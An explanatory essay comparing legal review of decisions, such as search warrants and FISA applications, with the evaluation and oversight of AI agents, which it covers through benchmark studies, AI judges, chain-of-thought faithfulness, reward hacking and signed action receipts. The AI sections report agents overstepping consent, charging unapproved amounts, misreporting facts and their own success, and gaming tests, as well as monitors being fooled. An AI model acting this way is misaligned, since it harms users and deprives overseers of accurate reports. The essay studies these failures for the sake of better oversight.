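Allen had given the strongest reply, which concerns risk, in another case earlier in 1996, *Gagliardi v. TriFoods*. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning a company $100 million or losing it $60 million. Its expected value is $20 million, so shareholders with money in many companies should want it. A director who owns one-thousandth of the shares can expect to gain $20,000. But if a loss carried even a 1 per cent chance that a court would make her repay all of it, her expected liability would be ½ × 0.01 × $60 million, or $300,000. She and any other sensible director in her position would therefore vote against the project.

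This is a good reason not to make directors pay for bad results, but a weaker one for judges to say nothing about the quality of a decision, particularly now that most large companies' charters already rule out damages for carelessness. It also does not support the presumption, which Mitchell attacks, that a board that followed the right steps got a fair price.

Agencies can also learn scripts. After the census case, an official with an awkward motive could state it and defend it, or she could be more careful about what she writes in emails. If she did the latter, a judge who read only the agency's file would probably not discover her motive.

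## Search warrants: judgement before the act

Judges reviewed the Trans Union sale and the census question after the decisions had been made. But in the United States, a police officer who wants to search a home normally has to persuade a judge beforehand to issue a search warrant, which is written permission for the search.

### From sworn statement to search

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, supported by an oath, and the warrant must describe the place to search and what to seize. Suppose an officer believes a stolen television is in a certain house. She writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of what she knows and how she knows it. A judge or magistrate reads it and decides whether its facts amount to probable cause. Nobody tells the householder, because he might move the television, so the judge hears only the officer's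 side.

Probable cause means roughly that a careful person who knew these facts would expect the officers to find evidence of a crime in that place. It takes more than a hunch, but courts have refused to put a number on it, and judges disagree about what the number would be. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) reports that 166 judges surveyed in 1982 gave an average of about 45 per cent, with answers ranging from 10 to 90. In 2016 another 124 judges averaged about 50. If the right figure is near 50 per cent, about half the searches that only just qualify will find nothing. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the judge was wrong to allow it.

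The warrant also limits where the officers may look. If the officer has shown probable cause only for a large television, she may not search small drawers. After the search, she files a return listing what she took. The return can prove what the officers found, but whether they had good grounds to search depends on the affidavit, which she wrote before anyone knew the result.

### Why the judge comes first

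Lawyers usually cite Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Johnson v. United States* (1948) for the reason behind this procedure. Police officers smelled burning opium outside a hotel room in Seattle. They went in without a warrant and without knowing who was there, arrested the only occupant, and found opium and smoking equipment. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction.

Jackson accepted that a magistrate might have issued a warrant because of the smell, but he objected that the officers had drawn the conclusion themselves. The police may rely on the ordinary inferences that reasonable people draw from evidence, he wrote, but "a neutral and detached magistrate" has to draw them, because an officer is "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". The officers in Seattle were right about the opium and may well have had good enough grounds to search, but they acted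 unlawfully because nobody independent had judged those grounds before they went in.

In Beck v. Ohio (1964), the Supreme Court gave another reason for judging an arrest or search before it happens. Police in Cleveland stopped William Beck in his car, arrested him and searched the car, where they found nothing. At the police station they found gambling slips in his sock. An officer testified that he had had "information" about Beck but never told the court what it was, and the justices reversed Beck's conviction. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a justification offered after the event is too likely to be "subtly influenced by the familiar shortcomings of hindsight judgment".

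An affidavit would have solved the problem in Beck, because the officer would have had to write down his information before he looked in the sock and couldn't have improved his reasons later. In Aguilar v. Texas (reproduced by Justia), also from 1964, the Court said that judges reviewing a warrant may consider only the information that the magistrate had. Public agencies face a similar rule when a court holds them to the reasons they gave at the time.

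A result can still be evidence about the decision behind it, and Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that courts should sometimes let juries weigh it. By the same reasoning, the slips in Beck's sock made it more likely that the officer's information was good. But suppose the police search 100 people on hunches and find something on 10. Prosecutors will charge those 10, and a judge who sees only their cases will see only searches that found something. The other 90 have no trial at which to object to the search. They could sue for damages, but de Figueiredo et al. describe such claims as exceedingly rare. A judge who has to approve every search beforehand would see all 100 requests.

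Some scholars think the Supreme Court has put too much weight on warrants. *Taking Warrants Seriously* (Bar-Gill and Friedman, 2012) sets out the dispute. Akhil Amar, a constitutional lawyer, would replace the preference for warrants with a general test of whether a search was reasonable. Carol Steiker defends the preference as a "triumph of rules over standards".

### Judges who knew what the search had found

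Psychologists can test Stewart's claim about hindsight. A judge sometimes rules on probable cause before a search, when an officer applies for a warrant, and sometimes afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude evidence that the police found without a warrant. The legal standard is the same, but a judge who rules after the search knows what the police found. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Some judges ruled without knowing what a search would find, while others ruled on the same facts after learning the result.

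The two groups ruled much alike, although earlier research on hindsight gave good reason to expect that the second group would find probable cause more often. Fischhoff's students, for example, could not ignore an ending even after he asked them to. One possible explanation for the judges' similar rulings is that they can compare the facts with a large body of decided cases on probable cause, instead of asking themselves how likely it had seemed that the drugs were there.

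The result probably doesn't extend to everything judges do. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes research in which professional judges decided whether someone had been negligent, a question with fewer fixed reference points. Earlier studies had found a clear hindsight effect in students and potential jurors, but the evidence on judges had been "sparse and mixed".

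Even for searches, the experiments test only part of Stewart's worry. Rachlinski and his co-authors gave both groups of judges the same facts. In a real hearing, the facts come from an officer who also knows what the search found. He may honestly remember the smell as stronger than it was, or forget the innocent explanation he had considered at the door. Even a judge with no hindsight bias would then be ruling on a distorted account. The experiments weaken the case for distrusting judges who rule after a search, but they barely affect the case for requiring an affidavit before it. They also don't address the most practical argument for a warrant, which is that a later ruling can exclude the evidence but can't undo the search.

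### Three minutes in Utah

Prior review also has to work in practice. Utah police apply for warrants through an electronic system that logs when the judge opens an affidavit and when she decides. De Figueiredo and his co-authors obtained the logs for 33,465 applications, which more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

| Decision | Applications | Median time | Fastest tenth took at most |
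|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 57 s |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 30 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s | 57 s |

Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually. Many applications were routine requests to take blood from a suspected drunk driver, but even without those, the median approval took only 3 minutes 11 seconds. The electronic system does not fully explain this speed, since researchers who sat in on 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 recorded a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

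De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved affidavits. The median review time alone, however, is compatible with a judge who reads the part that matters. The typical affidavit was 979 words long, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read, but only about 465 of those words set out the facts of the case. The rest was mostly standard wording and the officer's qualifications. An average adult could read the facts in two minutes, and a judge can probably read them faster.

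Judges also spent hardly any longer on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But judges who left an affidavit open while doing something else would weaken the correlation, and the researchers removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. After allowing for the type of case, the judge and the time of day, they found that every extra 600 words added about a minute.

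The individual warrants are harder to explain away. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which the police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge spent 39 seconds on an application to search a phone. The officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant named no owner or address, so it allowed the police to seize any rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The researchers think this mistake was probably harmless. They also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with very thin grounds. One let police take DNA from two people because there was a stolen gun in their car, with no explanation of what the DNA would show.

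The approval rate is harder to interpret than the speed. Judges would approve 98 per cent of applications if 98 per cent deserved approval and they made no mistakes, but also if only 80 per cent deserved it and they approved all of those and refused just one in ten of the rest. The first explanation could be true, because police officers learn what judges accept and have little reason to submit hopeless requests. The researchers say they don't know how many applications met the standard or how long a proper review should take. They also couldn't compare approved affidavits with refused ones, because the state had not kept the refused ones.

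Judges refused over 2,000 applications, so they weren't approving them automatically. But within the same district, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80 per cent. Judges didn't receive applications at random, so some of this gap may come from differences between the cases. Officers also told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did this with their weaker applications, the lenient judges were even more lenient than their approval rates suggest.

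The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained inaccuracies and methodological problems. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, accepted its findings and thought that other states probably have the same shortcomings.

A careless approval also tends to stand. Courts that later review a warrant defer substantially to the magistrate's decision, and may do so even when the magistrate barely reviewed the application. Under the "good-faith" rule, prosecutors can often use evidence from an invalid warrant if the police honestly relied on it. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 per cent.

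### What the applicant leaves out

More time would not have helped with errors that the judge could not see. The clearest evidence comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret federal court that approves wiretaps on suspected agents of foreign powers. Several layers of officials at the FBI and the Justice Department check applications, and the court's legal staff then review them before a judge does.

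In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four, but Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. For instance, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had given it information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. When a colleague asked about this before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source". The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. In January 2020 the Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

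Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was exceptional. FBI rules require a file of supporting documents for every fact in an application. His staff sampled 29 applications from eight field offices and reported in March 2020 that the FBI couldn't find the file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or facts without proper support, an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department reviewed the same applications and replied that very few of the errors were material, and that none had made the surveillance invalid. If the department's assessment of its own applications is right, the sample shows sloppy records more than wrongful wiretaps.

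Even a perfect file would not have prevented the worst failure in the Page case. Checking an application against its file is like an auditor's test of occurrence, which can't detect a missing entry. To discover that the FBI had left out Page's work with the other agency, someone would have had to start from everything the FBI knew and ask what the judge should be told.

Ordinary warrants have the same weakness. The police who broke into Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville in 2020 and killed her had a warrant. According to de Figueiredo et al., later investigations found that the officers who obtained it had lied under oath. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. A slower reading might have revealed how little evidence there was for entering without knocking, but it wouldn't necessarily have exposed the lie.

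### When there is no time to ask

Police don't need a warrant in an emergency. In Brigham City v. Stuart (2006), officers in Utah answered a complaint about a loud party and saw through a window a teenager punch a man, who spat blood into a sink. The Supreme Court held that they could go in at once. Police may also enter in hot pursuit of a suspect, or to stop someone from destroying evidence. A court can still review the entry later to decide whether the facts known to the officers made it reasonable, much as it does when police use force.

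In an emergency, the law accepts review after the search because a judge's decision would come too late to be useful. Waiting for a warrant makes sense when preventing the wrongful searches a judge would stop matters more than avoiding the harm that may happen during the wait. If a man is bleeding in a kitchen, the likely harm from waiting is serious enough to justify going in. In Johnson, nobody was hurt or running away, and the officers would have lost little by sending for a warrant.

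The time a judge takes to answer therefore affects what counts as an emergency. Alcohol disappears from a driver's blood within hours. In 2007 Utah's supreme court excused police who had taken a blood sample without a warrant, partly because getting a warrant in person was so slow. The state launched its electronic warrant system the next year, and a typical approval in a drink-driving case later took just under two minutes. In 2013, in Missouri v. McNeely, the US Supreme Court refused to treat every drink-driving case as an emergency. Faster review meant that judges reviewed more searches beforehand, but it also makes it easier for them to approve searches without thinking.

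Some emergency powers combine both kinds of review. The US Attorney General can authorise urgent foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court order, but the government has to apply to the court within seven days.

### Making the check a real one

Whoever reviews a warrant request has to be independent of the person making it. In the Coolidge case, the state's attorney general issued the search warrant while he was leading the murder investigation, and the Supreme Court held the warrant invalid. *Searches—In General*, by del Carmen and Walker, states the rule that a warrant is valid only if a neutral and detached magistrate issues it. Money can also compromise a magistrate. In Connally v. Georgia (1977), the Court rejected a system that paid justices of the peace five dollars for each warrant they issued and nothing for one they refused. Familiarity is harder to prevent by law. A Utah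 judge may see the same officer several times in a week but never hears from the people whose homes that officer searches.

A judge also needs time to read, but a minimum reading time would be a poor way to provide it because, as de Figueiredo and his co-authors point out, she could let the timer run and read no more than before. They prefer random audits, in which other judges review a sample of her decisions. Utah's judges handle search warrants alongside arrest warrants, bail decisions and protective orders, often at night, so more judges or specialist magistrates would also help. People who approve one request after another from an AI agent may need similar relief.

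The reviewer depends on the applicant for accurate facts, but she can insist on facts she is able to weigh. In Aguilar, the police had sworn only that they had "reliable information from a credible person" about drugs in a house. The Supreme Court found this inadequate because the magistrate could not tell how the informant knew or why anyone should believe him. The Court later relaxed its test for informants, but a magistrate still needs more than the officer's conclusion. A defendant can also have a warrant set aside if he shows that the officer lied in the affidavit, or was reckless about the truth, and the rest of the affidavit doesn't support the warrant. This deters lying only when someone with a motive to find the lie eventually reads the affidavit, and the targets of foreign-intelligence wiretaps almost never see the application.

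The outcomes of many searches can help show whether a judge requires enough evidence. One fruitless search is weak evidence that she doesn't, but if she approves 200 searches and only 20 find anything, she is probably accepting too little. Most judges never learn how often the searches they approve find anything, because nobody routinely sends them the returns from the warrants they signed.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse an application, and the refusal must have an effect. In Utah, judges later approved about seven in ten of the applications that a judge refused or officers withdrew at the first attempt. Officers submitted one application 17 times. The system may be working well, if officers found better evidence before reapplying. They may also have reworded the affidavit or waited for another judge. Nobody can find out which, because Utah deletes refused applications within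 weeks or months.

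## AI agents with the right result and the wrong procedure

People who test AI agents usually score the result and ignore how the agent reached it. They give the agent a task in a simulated workplace, let it finish, and compare the final state with the one they expected. For a programming task, they run tests on the finished code. For a customer-service task, they check whether the database holds the right bookings and payments.

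Grading an agent by checking the database is easy, and the agent can't change the result with a persuasive account of what it did. But an agent that asks a customer before cancelling her flight gets the same mark as one that cancels without asking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in these tests carry out any correctly written request, even one that the simulated company's policy forbids, so the policy holds only if the model follows it. An agent can also answer a question correctly from a document it had no permission to use. *GroundEval* (2026) calls such an answer "state-invalid correct".

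### Four checks on a customer-service agent

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents reach the right result by the wrong procedure on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

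They then compared what the agent saw, said and did:

- Did its actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done, and claim what it did?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data as its tools had returned them?

Two further checks were whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it had answered his questions. Cao and his co-authors called a run a "corrupt success" if it reached the right final state but failed any of the six checks.

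| Model and tasks | Successful runs | Successful with no violation | Share of successes with a violation | Tasks completed in all four trials | Completed in all four with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
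| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes involved a violation. A company choosing between Kimi and Mistral for its shop would pick Mistral on the usual score and Kimi on the stricter one. The last column matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with customers, and no model scored above 24 per cent there. If GPT-5 had the same 58 per cent chance of handling every retail task cleanly, it would get four clean trials in a row on only 11 per cent of tasks. It did so on 24 per cent, which suggests that it handled some tasks properly nearly every time and others hardly ever.

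The models also failed in different ways. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was doing something the policy forbade, which made up 35 per cent of its errors. It also tended to promise an action, get the customer's agreement, and never carry it out. Kimi mostly misdescribed the policy, for instance by inventing a 48-hour period for free cancellation. Mistral made up data, including a flight number and a price that no tool had returned.

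### An upgrade for $69

In one of the Mistral runs, the simulated customer, Omar Rossi, wants to upgrade his Newark-to-Chicago flight from basic economy to economy. The agent looks up his booking but doesn't look up any economy fares. It tells him that he paid $131, that the new price is an estimated $200, and that the difference is therefore $69. Rossi agrees to pay "the $69 difference" from his gift card. The agent makes the change, and the booking system charges the card $209.

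The agent then adds three free bags and changes the passenger's name, as Rossi asks. At the end the database holds the right cabin, passenger, bags and method of payment, so the run earns full marks. The scoring was also supposed to cover what the agent told the customer, but nobody had specified anything to check for this task, so that part passed automatically.

Cao and colleagues fault the agent for inventing the $131, ignoring what Rossi had agreed to, and making a payment without his consent to the amount. The evidence that it invented the $131 is weaker than they suggest. The booking record showed a payment of $161, but the new fares came to $340, which is $131 more than the $209 charge. The booking system therefore seems to have used the same figure as the agent, perhaps because the $161 included an extra such as insurance. They also write that Rossi left believing he had paid $69,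 but the agent told him in its next message about the $209 charge and the balance left on his card, and the simulated customer carried on.

The missing consent is still a serious fault. Rossi authorised a payment of $69, and telling him about the $209 afterwards gave him no chance to refuse it. Checking the database could not reveal this, because it recorded the charge but not the conversation.

In a GPT-5 run, the violation was a false statement to a human agent. A customer claimed to be a Gold member, and the AI agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to the human agent with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required, so the run counted as a success. But the summary might have led the human agent to pay her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

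### How far to trust the percentages

GPT-5 did most of the judging and was also one of the three models being tested. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed on 124. For other violations, they checked a random sample of 150, confirming 89 per cent, and used an automatic comparison with the expected actions for each task. These checks show that most of the violations GPT-5 reported were real, but not how many it missed.

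The automatic comparison can also penalize an allowed action that the test's designers didn't expect. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't let her cancel. GPT-5 correctly refuses and offers to book her a new flight, which the policy permits. She accepts, but the program playing the customer ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to book. The run scored full marks, but if the agent had made the permitted booking, the database would have changed and the score would have dropped to zero.

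The six checks also give every violation the same weight. Charging a card three times the agreed amount fails a run, but so does telling a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed and leaving out the exception for cabin upgrades. The share of successes with some fault, 27 to 78 per cent, is therefore larger than the share that would have harmed a customer. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones might behave better.

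### Newer models, judged by fixed rules

Newer models complete more tasks, but the gap remains. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, including several from the summer of 2026, on helping patients obtain care. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones that patient advocates had reviewed. In each, the agent has to find out which insurers, clinics and suppliers to deal with and get the patient's permission before acting for them. As each action happens, ordinary software checks whether the agent has the necessary permission, whether it has evidence for what it states, and whether the case prohibits the action. A language model translates the agent's requests into a form the software can process, but no AI judge contributes to the grade.

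Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921, or 28 per cent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 81.6 per cent, but it both completed the case and followed the procedure in only 52.5 per cent of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra completed far fewer cases, but broke a rule in only 14 per cent of the runs it completed, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.

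In one of the Opus 5 runs, a patient wants a mobility scooter. The agent asks whether it may contact his doctor's office and sign a consent form for that office, and he agrees. Without asking him, the agent ticks a box on the form confirming that he has reviewed when the permission ends and how to withdraw it. Later it books an assessment at a wheelchair clinic, gives the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and states that he has signed a consent covering the assessment. He had agreed only to contact with his doctor's office. Someone who later checked the file would find a completed consent form with the right name on it.

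Runs in which agents broke rules took 80 steps on average, against 56 for the others, so saving effort doesn't explain the violations well. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain them well either, since agents opened the guide on consent in 76 per cent of runs and still made permission errors in 29 per cent of those, compared with 39 per cent of the runs in which they didn't open it.

The study's weakest point is that no human advocate has attempted the same simulated cases. In seven of the hardest, agents reached the required outcomes 52 times but never followed the whole procedure, nearly always because they missed the same permission. The agents may share a blind spot, or the simulation may make that permission unreasonably easy to miss. If the simulation is at fault, up to a fifth of the 254 violations could be due more to the test than to the agents. Vasudevan and colleagues did confirm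 by computer that every case has a permitted route to the outcome. Two of the models could follow such a route but often couldn't find it themselves. When the researchers gave them the route, the share of runs that reached the outcome without a violation rose from 30 to 92 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44 to 97 per cent for Muse Spark 1.2.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also replaced the AI judge with fixed rules, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, reached the right final state in all four trials on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the type, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. The 37 rules covered only what software can read from the names, contents and order of the agent's requests, so they left out anything that depends on facts in the database or the tone of a message.

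### AI judges that believe what they read

Many rules can be checked only by reading the transcript. Vasudevan and colleagues had to leave 134 rules about conduct out of their grades because applying them takes judgement. Organisations can rarely pay people to read thousands of transcripts, so they give the job to another AI model.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such judges on the opposite kind of run, in which the agent claims success but has failed. He collected 9,876 runs on τ²-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed in its last message that something had happened, such as a refund, when the database showed it had not. He then asked five AI models to tell these runs from real successes. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the models the full task specification did not help.

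The judges tended to rate a run as complete when it ended confidently and as a failure when the agent admitted that it could not do something, regardless of what had happened. Hiding the final message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so confident endings don't fully explain their errors. A simple statistical program based on which words appear in the transcript scored 0.83. If staff had time to read only a tenth of the runs, they would see 72 per cent of the false successes if the program chose the runs, and 13 per cent if the best AI judge did. About half of the runs the program flagged would be false alarms. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

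If GPT-5 gave confident agents the benefit of the doubt in the same way, it would have missed violations, and the true share of corrupt successes on τ-bench would be higher than 27 to 78 per cent.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that letting an AI judge inspect the files and databases is not enough to ensure correct verdicts. They gave four judges the tools to check an agent's work, then added a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40 per cent of the verdicts they had got right without it. In most of the cases where a Claude model wrongly changed its verdict, it had investigated, written down the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert. A warning not to trust earlier reviews cut one judge's rate of harmful changes from 18 to 5 per cent,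 but it also cut the rate at which that judge accepted valid corrections from 30 to 12 per cent.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to limit what the judge takes on trust. One model works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, others run checks on the finished work, and ordinary software combines the results. The system can't pass the work on evidence from the agent's record alone. On 36 programming tasks with both good and bad attempts, it picked a good attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for the same model scoring transcripts. In two of its six misses, it approved a failed attempt by relying on evidence the agent had left behind. The same problem arises when an agent's own software writes its log.

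### Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If this text showed why a model did something, a reviewer could read the reasons as well as the actions. The question of the basing relation applies here as it does to a detective, because a model may not have acted for the reasons it wrote down.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours that answer, or data in the prompt that appear to give it away. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. This is like withdrawing the detective's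 fingerprint match, but it works better on a model because a tester can ask it the same question again from scratch.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was no shorter than the reasoning that mentioned it, and for Claude it was longer on average, which suggests the models weren't merely being brief. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

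These results show that a reviewer can't conclude that a reason played no part just because the model didn't write it down. Written reasoning may still be useful. A model can take a hint on a multiple-choice question without working anything out, but it may need to write down the steps of a long calculation or a complicated plan to complete it. Its written reasoning should be more informative about such tasks, which include many of the actions a reviewer would most want to catch.

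*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 paper by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for similar instructions about its final answers. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that can barely adjust its reasoning when asked is unlikely to be carefully composing it for a reader. But reasoning can be incomplete even when the model didn't write it to mislead.

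Studies of agents found further gaps between reasoning and action. Of the eight models Advani compared, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success. In its reasoning, it inferred that the requested change should have worked, and it then reported success without checking. In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues describe, Kimi's reasoning correctly gave a flight's departure time as 11 pm, but its message to the customer gave 5 pm. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the customer had been told the right time.

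Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model acted wrongly than that it acted properly. A plan to tick a box without asking the patient gives a reviewer good grounds to investigate the run. But if the text contains only acceptable reasons, the reviewer still has to compare them with what the model did, and ideally with what it does when those reasons are absent.

### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

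Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour to make it more common. They can reward the result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, or they can reward each step that a reviewer approves, whatever it leads to. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, described this choice in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* and argued for rewarding steps.

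If training rewarded results, the run with the $69 upgrade would receive the full reward, and the model would become more likely to do the same again. A reviewer who approved individual steps would see a request to charge $209 after the customer had agreed to $69, and would withhold the reward. In the patient-advocacy cases, Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 115 of its 141 runs. Rewarding outcomes would reinforce all 115, including 41 that broke a rule.

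Rewarding results also depends on measuring them well. Sun and colleagues describe a programming task that asked for a fast routine to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. The agent's program passed every test and earned full marks. Their verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries as large as 5 × 10²³, for which the program's answer failed the condition printed in the task. The official tests had checked correctness on just one matrix of each size. The speed test generated a hundred more per size but discarded the answers without checking them. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the scoring without doing the task. An honest mistake with very large numbers would look much the same, but the agent had found a similar failure in its own testing before it finished and left the faulty code in.

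Stuhlmüller and Byun's other main argument concerns tasks whose results are slow to arrive or hard to measure, such as long-term policy or research. A developer can't wait twenty years to find out whether a model's advice was good, but an expert can judge today whether each step of the reasoning behind it is sound.

One argument for rewarding results is that a program can check millions of answers, whereas judging the procedure requires a person to read and assess every step. A reviewer may also reject a good step because she doesn't understand it, which would limit the model to methods she already knows. DeepSeek gave similar practical reasons in 2025 when it described how it had trained R1. It had tried scoring individual steps, but found it hard to define a step or to tell automatically whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the program that did the scoring. It rewarded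 mainly correct answers instead, and R1 became one of the strongest models of its time. The research on human forecasters also supports rewarding results, since those who were held accountable for their accuracy did better than those who were held accountable for their process.

Experiments in mathematics offer some support both for training models on results and for training them on steps. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on school-level word problems. Models trained on results got about as many final answers right as models trained on steps, and required much less work by human labellers. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or feedback from a model that had learned to imitate it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14 per cent in the best earlier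 work. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems. The model trained on judgements of individual steps chose a correct solution 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the one trained only on final answers.

Mathematics suits this approach because an expert can usually tell whether a step is valid. Checking an agent's steps in other work is slower, but it can also improve the results. Sun and colleagues ran their verifier while an agent worked and reported failed checks to it before it finished. The agent completed 73 of 87 programming tasks, compared with 63 without this feedback. The feedback was not used for training, each version attempted each task only once, and the work took about ten times as long.

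A developer who rewards steps still has to decide whether to count the model's written reasoning among them. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it went on cheating but wrote about it less. Rewarding reasoning that looks proper may therefore remove the signs of cheating that make the reasoning worth reading. Rewarding proper actions carries less of this risk, because software can check them without reading the model's reasoning. For example, it can check that a patient agreed before his records went to a clinic.

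## Signed records of AI agents' actions: what they can settle

To check that a patient agreed before an agent sent his records to a clinic, software needs a record of the agreement and a record of the sending. The company that runs the agent usually keeps both and could edit either. If the patient later says he never agreed, the company has only its own logs to show him.

Several engineers have proposed that agents' software should issue signed receipts. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes one such design in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Toraman, of the company NordenSoft, submitted this version in August 2026 as an individual proposal. It is not a standard and expires in February 2027.

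### How a receipt works

Suppose the charity lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent asks to pay the £40,000 invoice. Software checks the agent's requests against the charity's rules before they reach the bank, and it writes one receipt for each request.

| Part of the receipt | What it contains for this payment |
|---|---|
| Time | When the software wrote the receipt, by its own clock |
| Agent | A name for the agent, and the kind of authority it acted under (a human, a service, a policy or a simulation) |
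| Action | The payment tool, a risk class, whether the action is reversible, and a fingerprint of the payment details |
| Verdict | One of seven words, including "allowed", "blocked", "deferred" and "executed" |
| Approval (optional) | An approver's name and a time |
| Policy (optional) | A fingerprint of the rules that the software applied |
| Chain | The receipt's number, its own fingerprint and the previous receipt's fingerprint |
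| Signature | The signature, and a label for the key that made it |

A receipt's verdict can be "blocked" or "deferred", so a receipt can record a payment that the agent requested but the software stopped. The charity's ledger would not include that payment.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from some data. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that match it. The charity can therefore show the receipt to outsiders without revealing the payee or the amount. But there are only ten million amounts below £100,000, counted in pence, so someone who knew the other details could try them all and look for a match. Toraman offers a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. This prevents guessing, but it also prevents outsiders without the key from checking the fingerprint.

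The software writes the receipt in a fixed format, calculates its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without contacting the charity. If someone changes "blocked" to "executed", the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

Farley (2026) explains in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, another individual Internet-Draft, that the reader has to get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise, a forger can write a false receipt, sign it with his own key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will pass the check. Farley, who works for a maker of such tools, calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance.

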